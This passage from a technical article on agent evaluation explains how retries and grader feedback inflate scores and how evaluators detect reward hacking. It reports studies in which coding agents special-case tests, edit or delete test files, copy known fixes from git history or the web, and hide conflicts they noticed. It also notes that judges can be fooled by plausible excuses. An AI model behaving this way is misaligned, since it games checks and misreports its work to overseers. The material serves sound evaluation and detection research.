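The any-run count doesn't show a 13-point difference in how often the designs succeed every time, which Bouchari and colleagues report in their consistency analysis. It also puts Claude Code at a disadvantage, because usage limits allowed it only one run per challenge. Its count of 19 came from 30 runs, while the others had 90 each. Per attempt, Claude Code did better than all three designs, but with only 30 runs, its lead over the best one could easily be due to chance.

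### Submissions to a grader that replies

Within a single attempt, an agent may be able to submit an answer, see whether it was right and submit another. These submissions aren't independent, so the formula for $k$ attempts doesn't apply. How much the agent can gain depends on what the reply to each submission contains.

A pass-or-fail reply carries at most one bit of information. A score out of $n$ tests can take $n+1$ values and carries up to $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which is about 5.7 for a typical SWE-bench task with 52 tests. A list of the failed tests carries up to $n$ bits. If only 5% of submissions pass, though, a pass-or-fail reply carries about 0.29 bits on average, because the agent could have predicted most of the failures.

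When an agent can submit many times, it matters a great deal whether the grader returns a partial score or only pass or fail. Take a form with 20 yes-or-no fields about which the agent knows nothing. If the grader returns the number of correct fields, the agent can change one field at a time, see whether the score goes up or down, and have a perfect form by the 21st submission. If the grader returns only pass or fail, each failure rules out just one of about a million combinations, and the agent needs about half a million submissions on average.

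Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this leak in machine learning competitions. On Kaggle, a site that hosts such contests, participants predict hidden labels and can submit repeatedly. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the data. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no skill at prediction:

1. Submit many random lists of yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
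3. For each label, take the majority vote of the lists kept.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With $k$ submissions and $n$ scored labels, the gain over chance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, a normal approximation puts the final list at about 57% on the leaderboard, though it still scores 50% on any other labels.

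The Ladder, their remedy, limits how often the leaderboard reveals new information. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the error under the attack on the ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. A participant can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

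Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard because there had been little overfitting. The attack therefore shows a worst case, not what usually happens. It is most directly relevant to agent developers, who may adjust a prompt or a harness dozens of times while watching the score on the same public benchmark. An agent working on a single task gets feedback only about that task. It can also use its submissions to work out what hidden tests contain, but that is a separate problem.

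The best recent measurements of how feedback affects results on single tasks come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each condition. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition it was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, its partial score), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. An attempt counted as solved if any submission in it was correct.

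| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The effect of feedback was statistically significant only on the first two of these. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting with feedback about doubled the score, and reaching 90% of that gain took 13 submissions. People who need the answer to such a question don't have a grader that already knows it, so a score obtained this way reflects conditions that rarely occur outside the test.

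The scores in the middle column also include some help. The models got no feedback, but the evaluators, who had the answers, gave credit for the best submission. In a secondary analysis, McFadyen and colleagues instead counted the first or last submission, which they consider closer to real use, and solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

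### When retrying is fair

Retrying belongs in the score if the agent's user could also retry. This requires that failed attempts use few resources and can be undone, and that there is a way to recognise success. Writing a program against an existing test suite and searching for a formal proof, which software can check, both meet these conditions. The retry baseline of Kapoor and colleagues used the example tests that came with each problem, so a user could have done the same.

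Brown and colleagues treat SWE-bench as a task with an automatic checker. The evaluator does have one, but a user who has just reported a bug doesn't have one yet, because the developers wrote the decisive tests for their own fix. The 56% achieved with 250 attempts therefore applies only to a user who already has those tests.

Scores that allow retries mislead most when failed attempts do lasting damage. A refund agent that finds the right order 5% of the time has a pass@50 of 92% if the database is restored after every attempt. In a real shop, it would make 19 wrong refunds, on average, before the right one, and the shop couldn't undo them by restoring a database.

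For attack capabilities, leaving out retries can do more harm than counting them. An attacker may be satisfied with one success in fifty tries, and in a capture-the-flag task the secret string proves the success. (A real target might notice the 49 failures, but these tests rarely model detection.) In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's 80% time horizon on such tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. An agent with a small budget may therefore score low only because it ran out of tokens.

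These findings are consistent with those of Kapoor and colleagues, because the right budget depends on what an evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator measuring what a determined user could achieve should allow a large budget and report it, while one comparing how well two agents are designed should give both the same budget. Irregular's *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, is useful for both purposes. At 10 dollars per attempt, roughly what AISI paid at its largest budget, an agent that passes 5% of attempts costs 200 dollars per success. A reader can compare that figure, unlike the same agent's pass@50 of 92%, with the price of having a person do the work.

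### What to fix beforehand and report

Four things determine how much luck and retrying can add, and an evaluator should settle all of them before the first run.

- Attempts. State how many there were per task, and whether the score is an average or counts the best. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark with 480 tasks, collects eight attempts per task; *APEX-Agents* ranks agents by pass@1 and gives pass@8 only as an indicative ceiling. A stricter alternative to "solved at least once" is the rule of McFadyen and colleagues, who count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent attempts solve it.
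- Submissions. Say how many answers the agent could submit within an attempt, and whether the first, the last or the best one counted.
- Feedback. Describe exactly what the agent saw after each submission: nothing, pass or fail, a score, or the names of failed tests. Say also whether anything carried over to the next attempt. In the protocol of *ThunderSync* (2026), a method for speeding up agent training, each attempt starts with a fresh environment and history and receives nothing from earlier ones.
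- Budget. Give the limits on tokens, turns, time and money per attempt as well as the total. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) writes the measure as PASS@(k,T), for $k$ attempts of at most $T$ rounds of interaction each.

The score depends on how the evaluator divides the total budget as well as on its size. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with the best of ten attempts, each a tenth as long. Splitting the budget this way raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did better with the single long attempt.

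Reruns also need a rule, because they can easily add extra attempts without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent passes half its attempts, and the evaluators check only the failures for technical faults. If they wrongly attribute a fifth of those failures to the infrastructure and rerun them, the pass rate rises from 50% to 55%. *ThunderSync* allows a rerun only for a confirmed infrastructure fault, keeps every rerun in the record, and counts an exhausted budget as a failure. A task that stays unavailable remains in the denominator, and the evaluation is considered incomplete.

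*Embodied Playground* (2026), a robotics benchmark, provides such a record. It scores the first two valid attempts at each condition and stops at the first success. For GPT-6 Astra it lists 846 attempts, of which 736 counted, 69 failed for technical reasons and 41 fell outside the limit of two. The score excludes all 41, including two that succeeded.

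## Building tests that reveal special-casing and altered tests

An agent that can read the tests it has to pass may *special-case* them, which means writing code that returns the expected answers for those inputs without solving the general problem. It may also change the tests, and either way the attempt can pass. An evaluator who designs the tasks can expose such passes in four ways.

| Design | What it detects | What it misses |
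|---|---|---|
| Tests that contradict the specification | Any special-casing or test editing that succeeds | Failed attempts at cheating, and behaviour on tasks the agent could solve honestly |
| Held-out tests, which the agent never sees | Code that works only on the visible tests | Shortcuts that also work on the hidden inputs (it also flags honest mistakes) |
| Comparing the test files before and after the attempt | Edited or deleted tests | Special-casing, and edits that the agent reverses before it stops |
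| A language model that reads the submission | Special-casing that shows in the code | Edits to files outside the submission, and shortcuts with a plausible excuse |

### Tests that no correct solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, turned two existing benchmarks into sets of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. One was SWE-bench and the other LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They proceeded as follows:

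1. A language model altered each task's tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* change gives a single test a wrong expected value, for example 5 where the specification implies 4. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so the same input must give both 4 and 5.
2. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the developers' own fix and on an empty patch. If either passed, they threw the altered task out. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.
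3. They told the agent to follow the specification, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.
4. They counted every pass as a cheat.

This left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 contest problems, each in both versions. The contest problems did not go through the second step because they had no reference solutions.

The claim that every pass is a cheat is safest for the conflicting version, since no legitimate function returns two different values for the same input. For the one-off version, the claim holds only if the specification rules out the altered value. Bug reports often leave details open, so a correct solution could still pass the altered test even though the developers' fix fails it.

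GPT-5 did best on the original tasks among the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. It passed 54.0% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Models cheated by editing tests, special-casing, changing how values compare with each other, or storing hidden state so that repeated calls gave different answers. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheats.

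Zhong and colleagues also varied the set-up, and the rates moved a good deal:

- Prompt. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. The strictest prompt brought them down to 1% and 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks the wording mattered less, and GPT-5 went from 66% under a looser prompt to 54% under the strict one.
- Test access. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Read-only tests restored the honest scores and blocked edits, though not special-casing.
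- Scaffold (the harness around the model). On SWE-bench, a fuller set of tools raised both honest performance and cheating.
- Feedback. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.
- A way out. When agents could end the attempt by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

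Harder tasks did not produce more cheating. Agents cheated most on tasks whose original versions were easy.

### Rates for 2026 models

Two 2026 studies apply the same idea to newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested three Claude models on the altered contest problems. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). No model passed a conflicting task, so Sonnet's 21.7% is the average of 43% on one-off tasks and zero on conflicting ones, and it would change with a different mix of the two.

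For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, in 120 episodes each. Sonnet 5.5's cheating rate is therefore 43% on one set of one-off contradictions and 0% on another. The two sets differed in tasks, prompts and tools, and nobody has isolated the cause of the gap, so neither number can be taken as the model's general rate of cheating.

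It is debatable whether all of this counts as cheating. Ozer and Nti told agents to implement the specification and also that the task is accepted when all tests pass, without saying which took priority. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority, no model cheated in 280 further episodes across seven models. Much of the original cheating rate thus reflects how models resolved an unclear instruction. The models' silence is harder to excuse, because the three that cheated had noted the conflict between the specification and the tests in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

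Zhong and colleagues had told GPT-5 to stop, so unclear instructions don't explain its 54%. In Ghosh's study, adding one sentence that prohibited special-casing cut Sonnet's cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. One added sentence also nearly ended the behaviour in Ozer and Nti's study. But both studies used small, self-contained problems, the kind on which prompts also worked best in 2025, so they give little reason to expect one sentence to work as well in a large code base.

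Contradictory tests give clean labels, but they measure only what an agent does when it cannot succeed honestly, and most benchmark tasks can be solved. To learn how often an agent special-cases a task it could have solved, an evaluator needs tests that a correct solution passes.

### Held-out tests and the gap

A *held-out test* is one that the agent never sees and that the evaluator runs after the agent has stopped. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. They pass every test, so the tests are at least consistent with each other.

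The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for instance, visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The measure is the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of that suite's tests that the finished program passes.

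Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two grew with the size of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Program size explains only part of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21), so the 27-point increase applies to the worst runs and does not predict the result for a typical program.

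Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap" and hold that a genuine implementation should have none. Three of their own cases show that the name covers too much:

- One agent's C compiler was a 2,900-line lookup table of answers to the visible tests. It scored 97% on those and 0% on the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent had already found a genuine compiler that scored 53% and 43%, but it kept the lookup table because the visible score was higher.
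- A database program scored 100% and 35%. Each feature worked alone, but the parts did not share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues say themselves that this was not deliberate.
- A third program, a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, scored 97.8% and 83.3%. Its developers had never used SpecBench, so it could not have been fitted to the visible tests. The gap of 14.5 points arose almost entirely because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected.

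Manual inspection showed that deliberate exploits were rare and unfinished work was common. A small gap does not prove quality either, because a program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero.

### Why EvilGenie found little use for held-out tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They then compared three detectors (held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and language-model judges) with human review of the submissions that any detector flagged. The judges did well, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little.

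Fourteen submissions from three commercial coding agents passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacks, three as *heuristics* (partial methods that happen to work on many inputs) and four as honest mistakes (three slow algorithms and one missed edge case). Most of the hacks occurred on the nine problems, out of 154, whose tests were defective because they rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145 problems, the published percentages work out to nine submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, including two hacks, three heuristics and four honest mistakes.

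Held-out tests also missed three heuristics from Claude Code, which passed every visible and hidden test. Some submissions with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so an evaluator who examined only the passes would not have found them.

The two benchmarks' results conflict less than they seem to. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so a shortcut that exploits a pattern in the pool often passes both. SpecBench's hidden tests check combinations that the visible tests leave out. Program size also matters. A judge can read a whole contest solution, which has few separate parts that might fail to fit together, while a compiler runs to thousands of lines.

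The researchers were also asking different questions. Gabor and colleagues wanted to know whether failing held-out tests shows that an agent cheated, and by that standard SpecBench's database program is a false alarm. EvilGenie's four honest mistakes, however, count as correct findings for Zhao and colleagues' question, which was how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

The same difference helps explain why findings on stronger models conflict. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, while Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models on SpecBench. ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that succeed, and passing an impossible test takes some skill. The SpecBench gap includes unfinished work, which weaker models leave more of.

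### Reading a gap of 90% against 60%

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, each with a visible and a held-out suite. It passes the visible suite on 90 tasks and the held-out suite on 60. The evaluator should first count each combination of results, because the gap is only a net figure:

| | Passes held-out suite | Fails held-out suite |
|---|---|---|
| Passes visible suite | 58 | 32 |
| Fails visible suite | 2 | 8 |

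The gap is 32 − 2 = 30 points, and there are 32 submissions to explain. They could include special-casing, honest work that doesn't meet the full specification, ordinary bugs, and sound programs that a faulty held-out test rejected. Any guess at how many are hacks would be uncertain. If the share of hacks matched the share across EvilGenie's 14 cases, 16 of the 32 would be hacks, but if it matched the share on EvilGenie's sound problems, about seven would be.

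The evaluator can separate the causes in three steps (the numbers continue the invented example):

1. Check the held-out tests against the specification and a reference solution. Suppose two of the 32 submissions failed only because a test rejected a valid answer. That leaves 30.
2. Write a second hidden suite of the same kind as the visible tests, with new inputs. Code that recognises the old inputs tends to fail it, while a program whose features work separately should pass. Suppose 20 of the 30 pass this suite and fail only when features combine. Those are mostly unfinished work.
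3. Read the other ten, looking for branches that make sense only for a known test input. Suppose seven have them and three are honest slips, such as an algorithm that is too slow.

Special-casing then accounts for seven of the 90 visible passes, or about 8%. Counting the whole gap as cheating would have given 30 cases, over four times as many. The evaluator should also read a sample of the 58 submissions that passed both suites, since a heuristic can pass both.

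The number of failed tests is a weaker clue. The honest but incorrect solutions in EvilGenie each failed one held-out test, and the lookup table in SpecBench failed all of its held-out tests. But the database program failed 65% without any special-casing.

A control run can show how much of the gap would remain if the agent never saw the tests. Suppose the same agent works from the specification alone and passes the visible suite on 75 tasks and the held-out suite on 57. It had no tests to fit its code to, so the held-out suite must be harder, which accounts for 18 points. The other 12 points of the original gap come from access to the visible tests. They are not all special-casing, because an honest programmer also uses failing tests to find bugs.

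Zhao and colleagues tried the opposite change: they showed agents some tests that combine features, while keeping the held-out suite fixed. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. On the C compiler, however, the gap grew by 25 points. Adding visible tests is therefore worth trying, but it does not reliably narrow the gap.

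### Edited files and model judges

To detect edits, the evaluator stores a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each test file at the start and compares it with the file's hash at the end. This check is easy to run and exact, but it doesn't show why a file changed. In EvilGenie, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in several runs after its correct solution had passed, apparently out of a habit of tidying up.

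How much a check for edited tests catches depends on the model. It would have found most of the Claude cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks in 2025, but none of the 55 cheats that Ghosh collected from newer Claude models, because all of those were special-casing. Restoring the original tests before grading, as SWE-bench does, keeps an agent's edits to them from affecting its grade, but an evaluator who wants to know whether agents try to edit tests still has to record the changes.

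In EvilGenie, a model judge receives the problem statement and the final code, and labels the submission a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and had no known misses. The test was small, with 12 true cases among 308 submissions. People reviewed only the flagged submissions and a few others, so a cheat that every detector missed could have gone unnoticed.

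Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. Each flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. The rules missed special cases that contained no value copied from the tests, such as a branch for an input of zero.

These were all short programs. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one miss, the judge accepted the agent's claim that the wrong behaviour was for backward compatibility. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild whole programs, nine judges disagreed with each other on 40–57% of the stronger models' tasks.

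### When the agent edits a test and also solves the task

The two detectors can give different results for the same attempt, so the rate of reward hacking depends on the definition. An attempt counts as reward hacking under an *artefact-based* definition if the submission is not a real solution. It counts under an *act-based* definition if the agent did something forbidden along the way, whatever it submitted.

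Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight models on EvilGenie's nine defective problems, five times each, for 360 runs per condition. A run counted as reward hacking if a judge found hard-coded answers in the final code or if the agent had changed a test file. In the baseline condition, 85 runs counted as reward hacking, 50 for hard-coded answers and 35 for changed test files. But independent validators found the submitted solution correct in 30 of those 35 runs.

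One of the other conditions added a written policy against reward hacking and an *escalation channel*, a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer. Gomez published the counts for both conditions, so a reader can apply other definitions:

| What counts as reward hacking | Baseline | With policy and reporting tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding or any test edit | 85 (23.6%) | 19 (5.3%) | 78% |
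| The same, without edits beside a correct solution | 55 (15.3%) | 13 (3.6%) | 76% |
| Hard-coding only | 50 (13.9%) | 4 (1.1%) | 92% |

The intervention works under every definition of an edit, but the baseline rate ranges from 14% to 24% depending on which one is used. The choice of definition also affects some models more than others, because the two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits across the four main conditions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, excluding edits made alongside a correct solution halves the rate over those conditions, from 46 of 180 runs to 23. Tools may explain part of the difference between models. The three OpenAI models made only one edit, and they had no text editor, although they could still change files from the command line.

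Gomez prefers the act-based definition because researchers can set it before the runs and don't have to judge whether each solution is correct. It also matches the way policies are written, as lists of prohibited acts. However, the tests in these nine problems were defective, and the baseline system prompt did not forbid editing them. Gabor and colleagues concede that repairing such a test could be benign or even desirable. But a developer who repaired one would normally mention it, and the agents mentioned the change in their submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 runs.

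The better definition depends on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that an agent can solve the problems, a correct solution counts as a success even if the agent also edited a test. If it is meant to show that the agent can work unsupervised in a shared code base, the edit matters even when the solution is right. An evaluator can serve readers interested in either question by publishing the two counts separately, as Gomez did.

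The reporting tool also helps whoever maintains the tests. Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the problem's actual defect. The instructions told agents that a report is always preferable to gaming the tests, so agents might use the tool less without that advice. Pooled solve rates did not fall detectably when agents had both the tool and the policy (50.6% at baseline and 52.5% with both).

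## Auditing the passes on an existing benchmark

Impossible tasks and held-out tests have to be in place before the agent starts. Most published scores come from benchmarks that have neither, but an evaluator who kept the trajectories can still check which passes the agent earned.

Scale AI, the data company that built SWE-bench Pro (a benchmark of long programming tasks), did a large audit of this kind in September 2026. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) reports on 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 cohorts, where a cohort is one model on one benchmark. The audit covered SWE-bench Pro V1.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Agents' Last Exam, MCP Atlas (tasks that require online tools) and SWE Atlas TW (writing tests for existing code). The paper calls the share of passes that are unearned the *integrity gap*. This is $u$ in the earlier formula for the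 share of sound work, so an audit like this is one way to estimate it.

### From a pass to a verdict

Each passing trajectory goes through the same steps:

1. A program scans it for warning signs, such as commands that read the project's git history (its log of saved versions), contact with outside websites, or use of files that the grader depends on. If the agent read the git history, the program also compares what the command printed with what the agent submitted.
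2. A language model, the primary judge, reads the trajectory, the warning signs, the grader's output and the submission. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned *violation*. It does this for every pass, flagged or not, and the default label is legitimate.
3. A second judge looks for reasons to overturn the label. If the label is legitimate, this judge tries to establish a violation and does not see the first verdict. If the label is unearned, the judge sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and tests whether the evidence holds up.
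4. If the two judges disagree, a different model decides. This changed 7.9% of cases.

A pass counts as a violation only if there is direct evidence of three things. The first is a *mechanism*, meaning a concrete bypass, manipulation or deliberate misrepresentation. The second is *intent*, meaning that the agent knowingly chose the mechanism, though this isn't required if the act is deceptive in itself. The third is *relevance to the grade*, meaning that the mechanism affected the grading or the submitted answer, or that the agent meant it to. If the judges reject a pass but any of the required evidence is missing, they class it as unearned but not as a violation.

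On one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer, a hash. The agent made up a constant that gave a hash with the same beginning and submitted it, which is a violation. On an MCP Atlas task, the agent fetched a web page, got only an introductory fragment, and then claimed that the page listed an artwork as number 17. It had probably invented this, but there was no evidence that the claim was aimed at a weakness in the grading or had caused the pass, so the pass is unearned, not a violation.

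Violations and other unearned passes call for different fixes. A violation means the agent could reach something it shouldn't have been able to, while other unearned passes mostly mean the grader checks too little. The violation rate is also a firmer figure than the integrity gap, because the gap includes some debatable categories below the level of a violation. One covers agents whose edits spread well beyond the task, which by the category's own definition does not establish that the pass was unearned. Another covers attempts at cheating that didn't produce the pass, so the agent may have earned it.

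Two of the researchers checked the pipeline by independently labelling 39 trajectories. They agreed on legitimate versus unearned in 34 cases and on the exact label in 31, and the pipeline matched them on all 31. However, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25 for legitimate versus unearned, and the same labeller was harsher in every disagreement. These figures are consistent with both people calling 33 passes unearned and just one legitimate. The check therefore supports the pipeline's verdict when it rejects a pass, but it offers almost no evidence about the passes the pipeline accepts, which make up about nine in ten of the passed tasks. The number of unearned passes among them is unknown.

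### The rates on SWE-bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compared each developer's models on matched tasks, meaning tasks that the models had all passed. For each developer's newest model, they used only the matched tasks that it had also passed. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks passed | Matched tasks | With a violation | Rate (95% interval) |
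|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 66 of 70 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38%) |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 52 of 70 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 of 70 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 of 104 | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 of 104 | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 of 104 | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) |

The changes are far too large to be sampling noise, and they can reverse a ranking. Fable 5 passed 16 more tasks than Fable 5.1, but only 13 of its passes involved no violation, compared with 32 of Fable 5.1's.

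The data don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI taught their models to cheat and then taught them not to, because the runs differed in more than the model. Luo and colleagues took the runs from existing records and did not standardise whether the agent could reach the git history or the internet. An agent that cannot reach the answer has a violation rate near zero even if it would cheat given the chance. The researchers say that a change of configuration may have contributed to the fall, and they do not attribute it to better alignment.

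Opus 4.7 also had three attempts per task in which to commit a violation, while Fable 5 had one. If Opus 4.7 passed every attempt and had an independent 9% chance of cheating on each, three attempts would be enough to produce its 24%. With equal attempts, the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 would probably look even steeper.

When a model stops copying the answer to a task it can't otherwise solve, it fails the task, which then drops out of the violation rate because the rate covers only passed tasks. Fable 5.1 lost 13 of the 49 matched tasks this way, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 has 24 violations, or 67%, so the loss of tasks explains only about 7 points of the fall from 73% to 11%. It explains even less for GPT-6 Astra, which had 71 fewer violations but only eight fewer passed tasks.

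Two of the three OpenAI models passed every task in their set, which suggests that the selection favoured tasks they had passed. If so, the 68% is a rate for the selected tasks, and the rate on the whole benchmark could be different.

On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13%. SWE-bench Pro stands out because its tasks are real bugs that developers have since fixed, so an agent may be able to find the existing fix. Most of the drop in the newest models' violation rates came from one category, which the researchers label a git exploit but define as any unauthorised use of reference solutions or hidden test data. In the cohorts compared across all five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol had 84 such cases and GPT-6 Astra had one.

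A model with a low violation rate can also have a large integrity gap. GPT-5.1 Codex had only two violations on SWE-bench Pro, but the judges found its passes on another 29 tasks unearned, for a gap of 30%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 had two violations and eight other unearned passes on 21 matched tasks, for a gap of 48%, though that figure is very uncertain with so few tasks.

### What METR and Cursor counted

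Two other audits reached figures that people often quote beside these, although they measure different things.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited its tasks in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, and Luo and colleagues cite it as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

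METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the agent could read the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and the scaffold was different. METR also searched for hacking differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, where scores have no fixed ceiling, it looked for implausibly high scores, and it read every run in the three groups of tasks where it found hacking. It found many failed attempts to hack that it could not have detected from the scores. On HCAST, where scores stop at 1, METR had another model flag suspicious runs and read only those. Some of the 43-fold difference could therefore reflect how thoroughly METR searched.

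Neither method finds every case. When METR tried both on the same RE-Bench runs of an older Claude model, the high-score method found three real cases and the model-based method found four. Two of these were found by both, for a total of five. METR concludes that its rates may be serious underestimates.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, audited 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An auditing agent read the task and the trajectory without being told whether the attempt had passed. This is a useful precaution, because a judge who knows that an attempt passed may read it more charitably. In 57% of the trajectories, Opus had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the git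 history. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

| Audit | Model and benchmark | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on HCAST | Any attempt to exploit the task, even a failed one | All runs | 0.7% |
| METR | o3 on RE-Bench | The same | All runs | 30.4% |
| Jain | Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | Retrieving the known fix | Passes | 63% |
| Luo and colleagues | Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro | A confirmed violation | Matched tasks passed | 73% |

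Correcting a pass rate requires the share of passes that are unearned, as in the last two rows. METR's rates can't be used for that because they include failed attempts to get an unearned pass. They are better suited to measuring how often an agent makes such attempts.

### Wrong answers that passed

Reading trajectories works well for catching copied answers but is less reliable for catching wrong code that looks like an honest attempt. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits passes by writing new tests after the agent has finished. An auditing agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes a test for each one the submission may violate. A test counts against the submission only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. A reviewing agent then throws out any test that checks for something the task didn't require.

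On five coding benchmarks, the audit refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passes (34.4%) and lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One task called for a compressed file smaller than a given size. The agent cut a piece off the end of a valid file, which made it smaller but unreadable. The agent passed because the official test checked only the file's length.

TESTJACK cannot catch an agent that copies the reference solution exactly, because the reference solution has to pass every new test. The 34.4% therefore leaves out most of what Jain found. An evaluator who wants to measure the whole integrity gap needs both kinds of audit, and should count a pass only once if both reject it.

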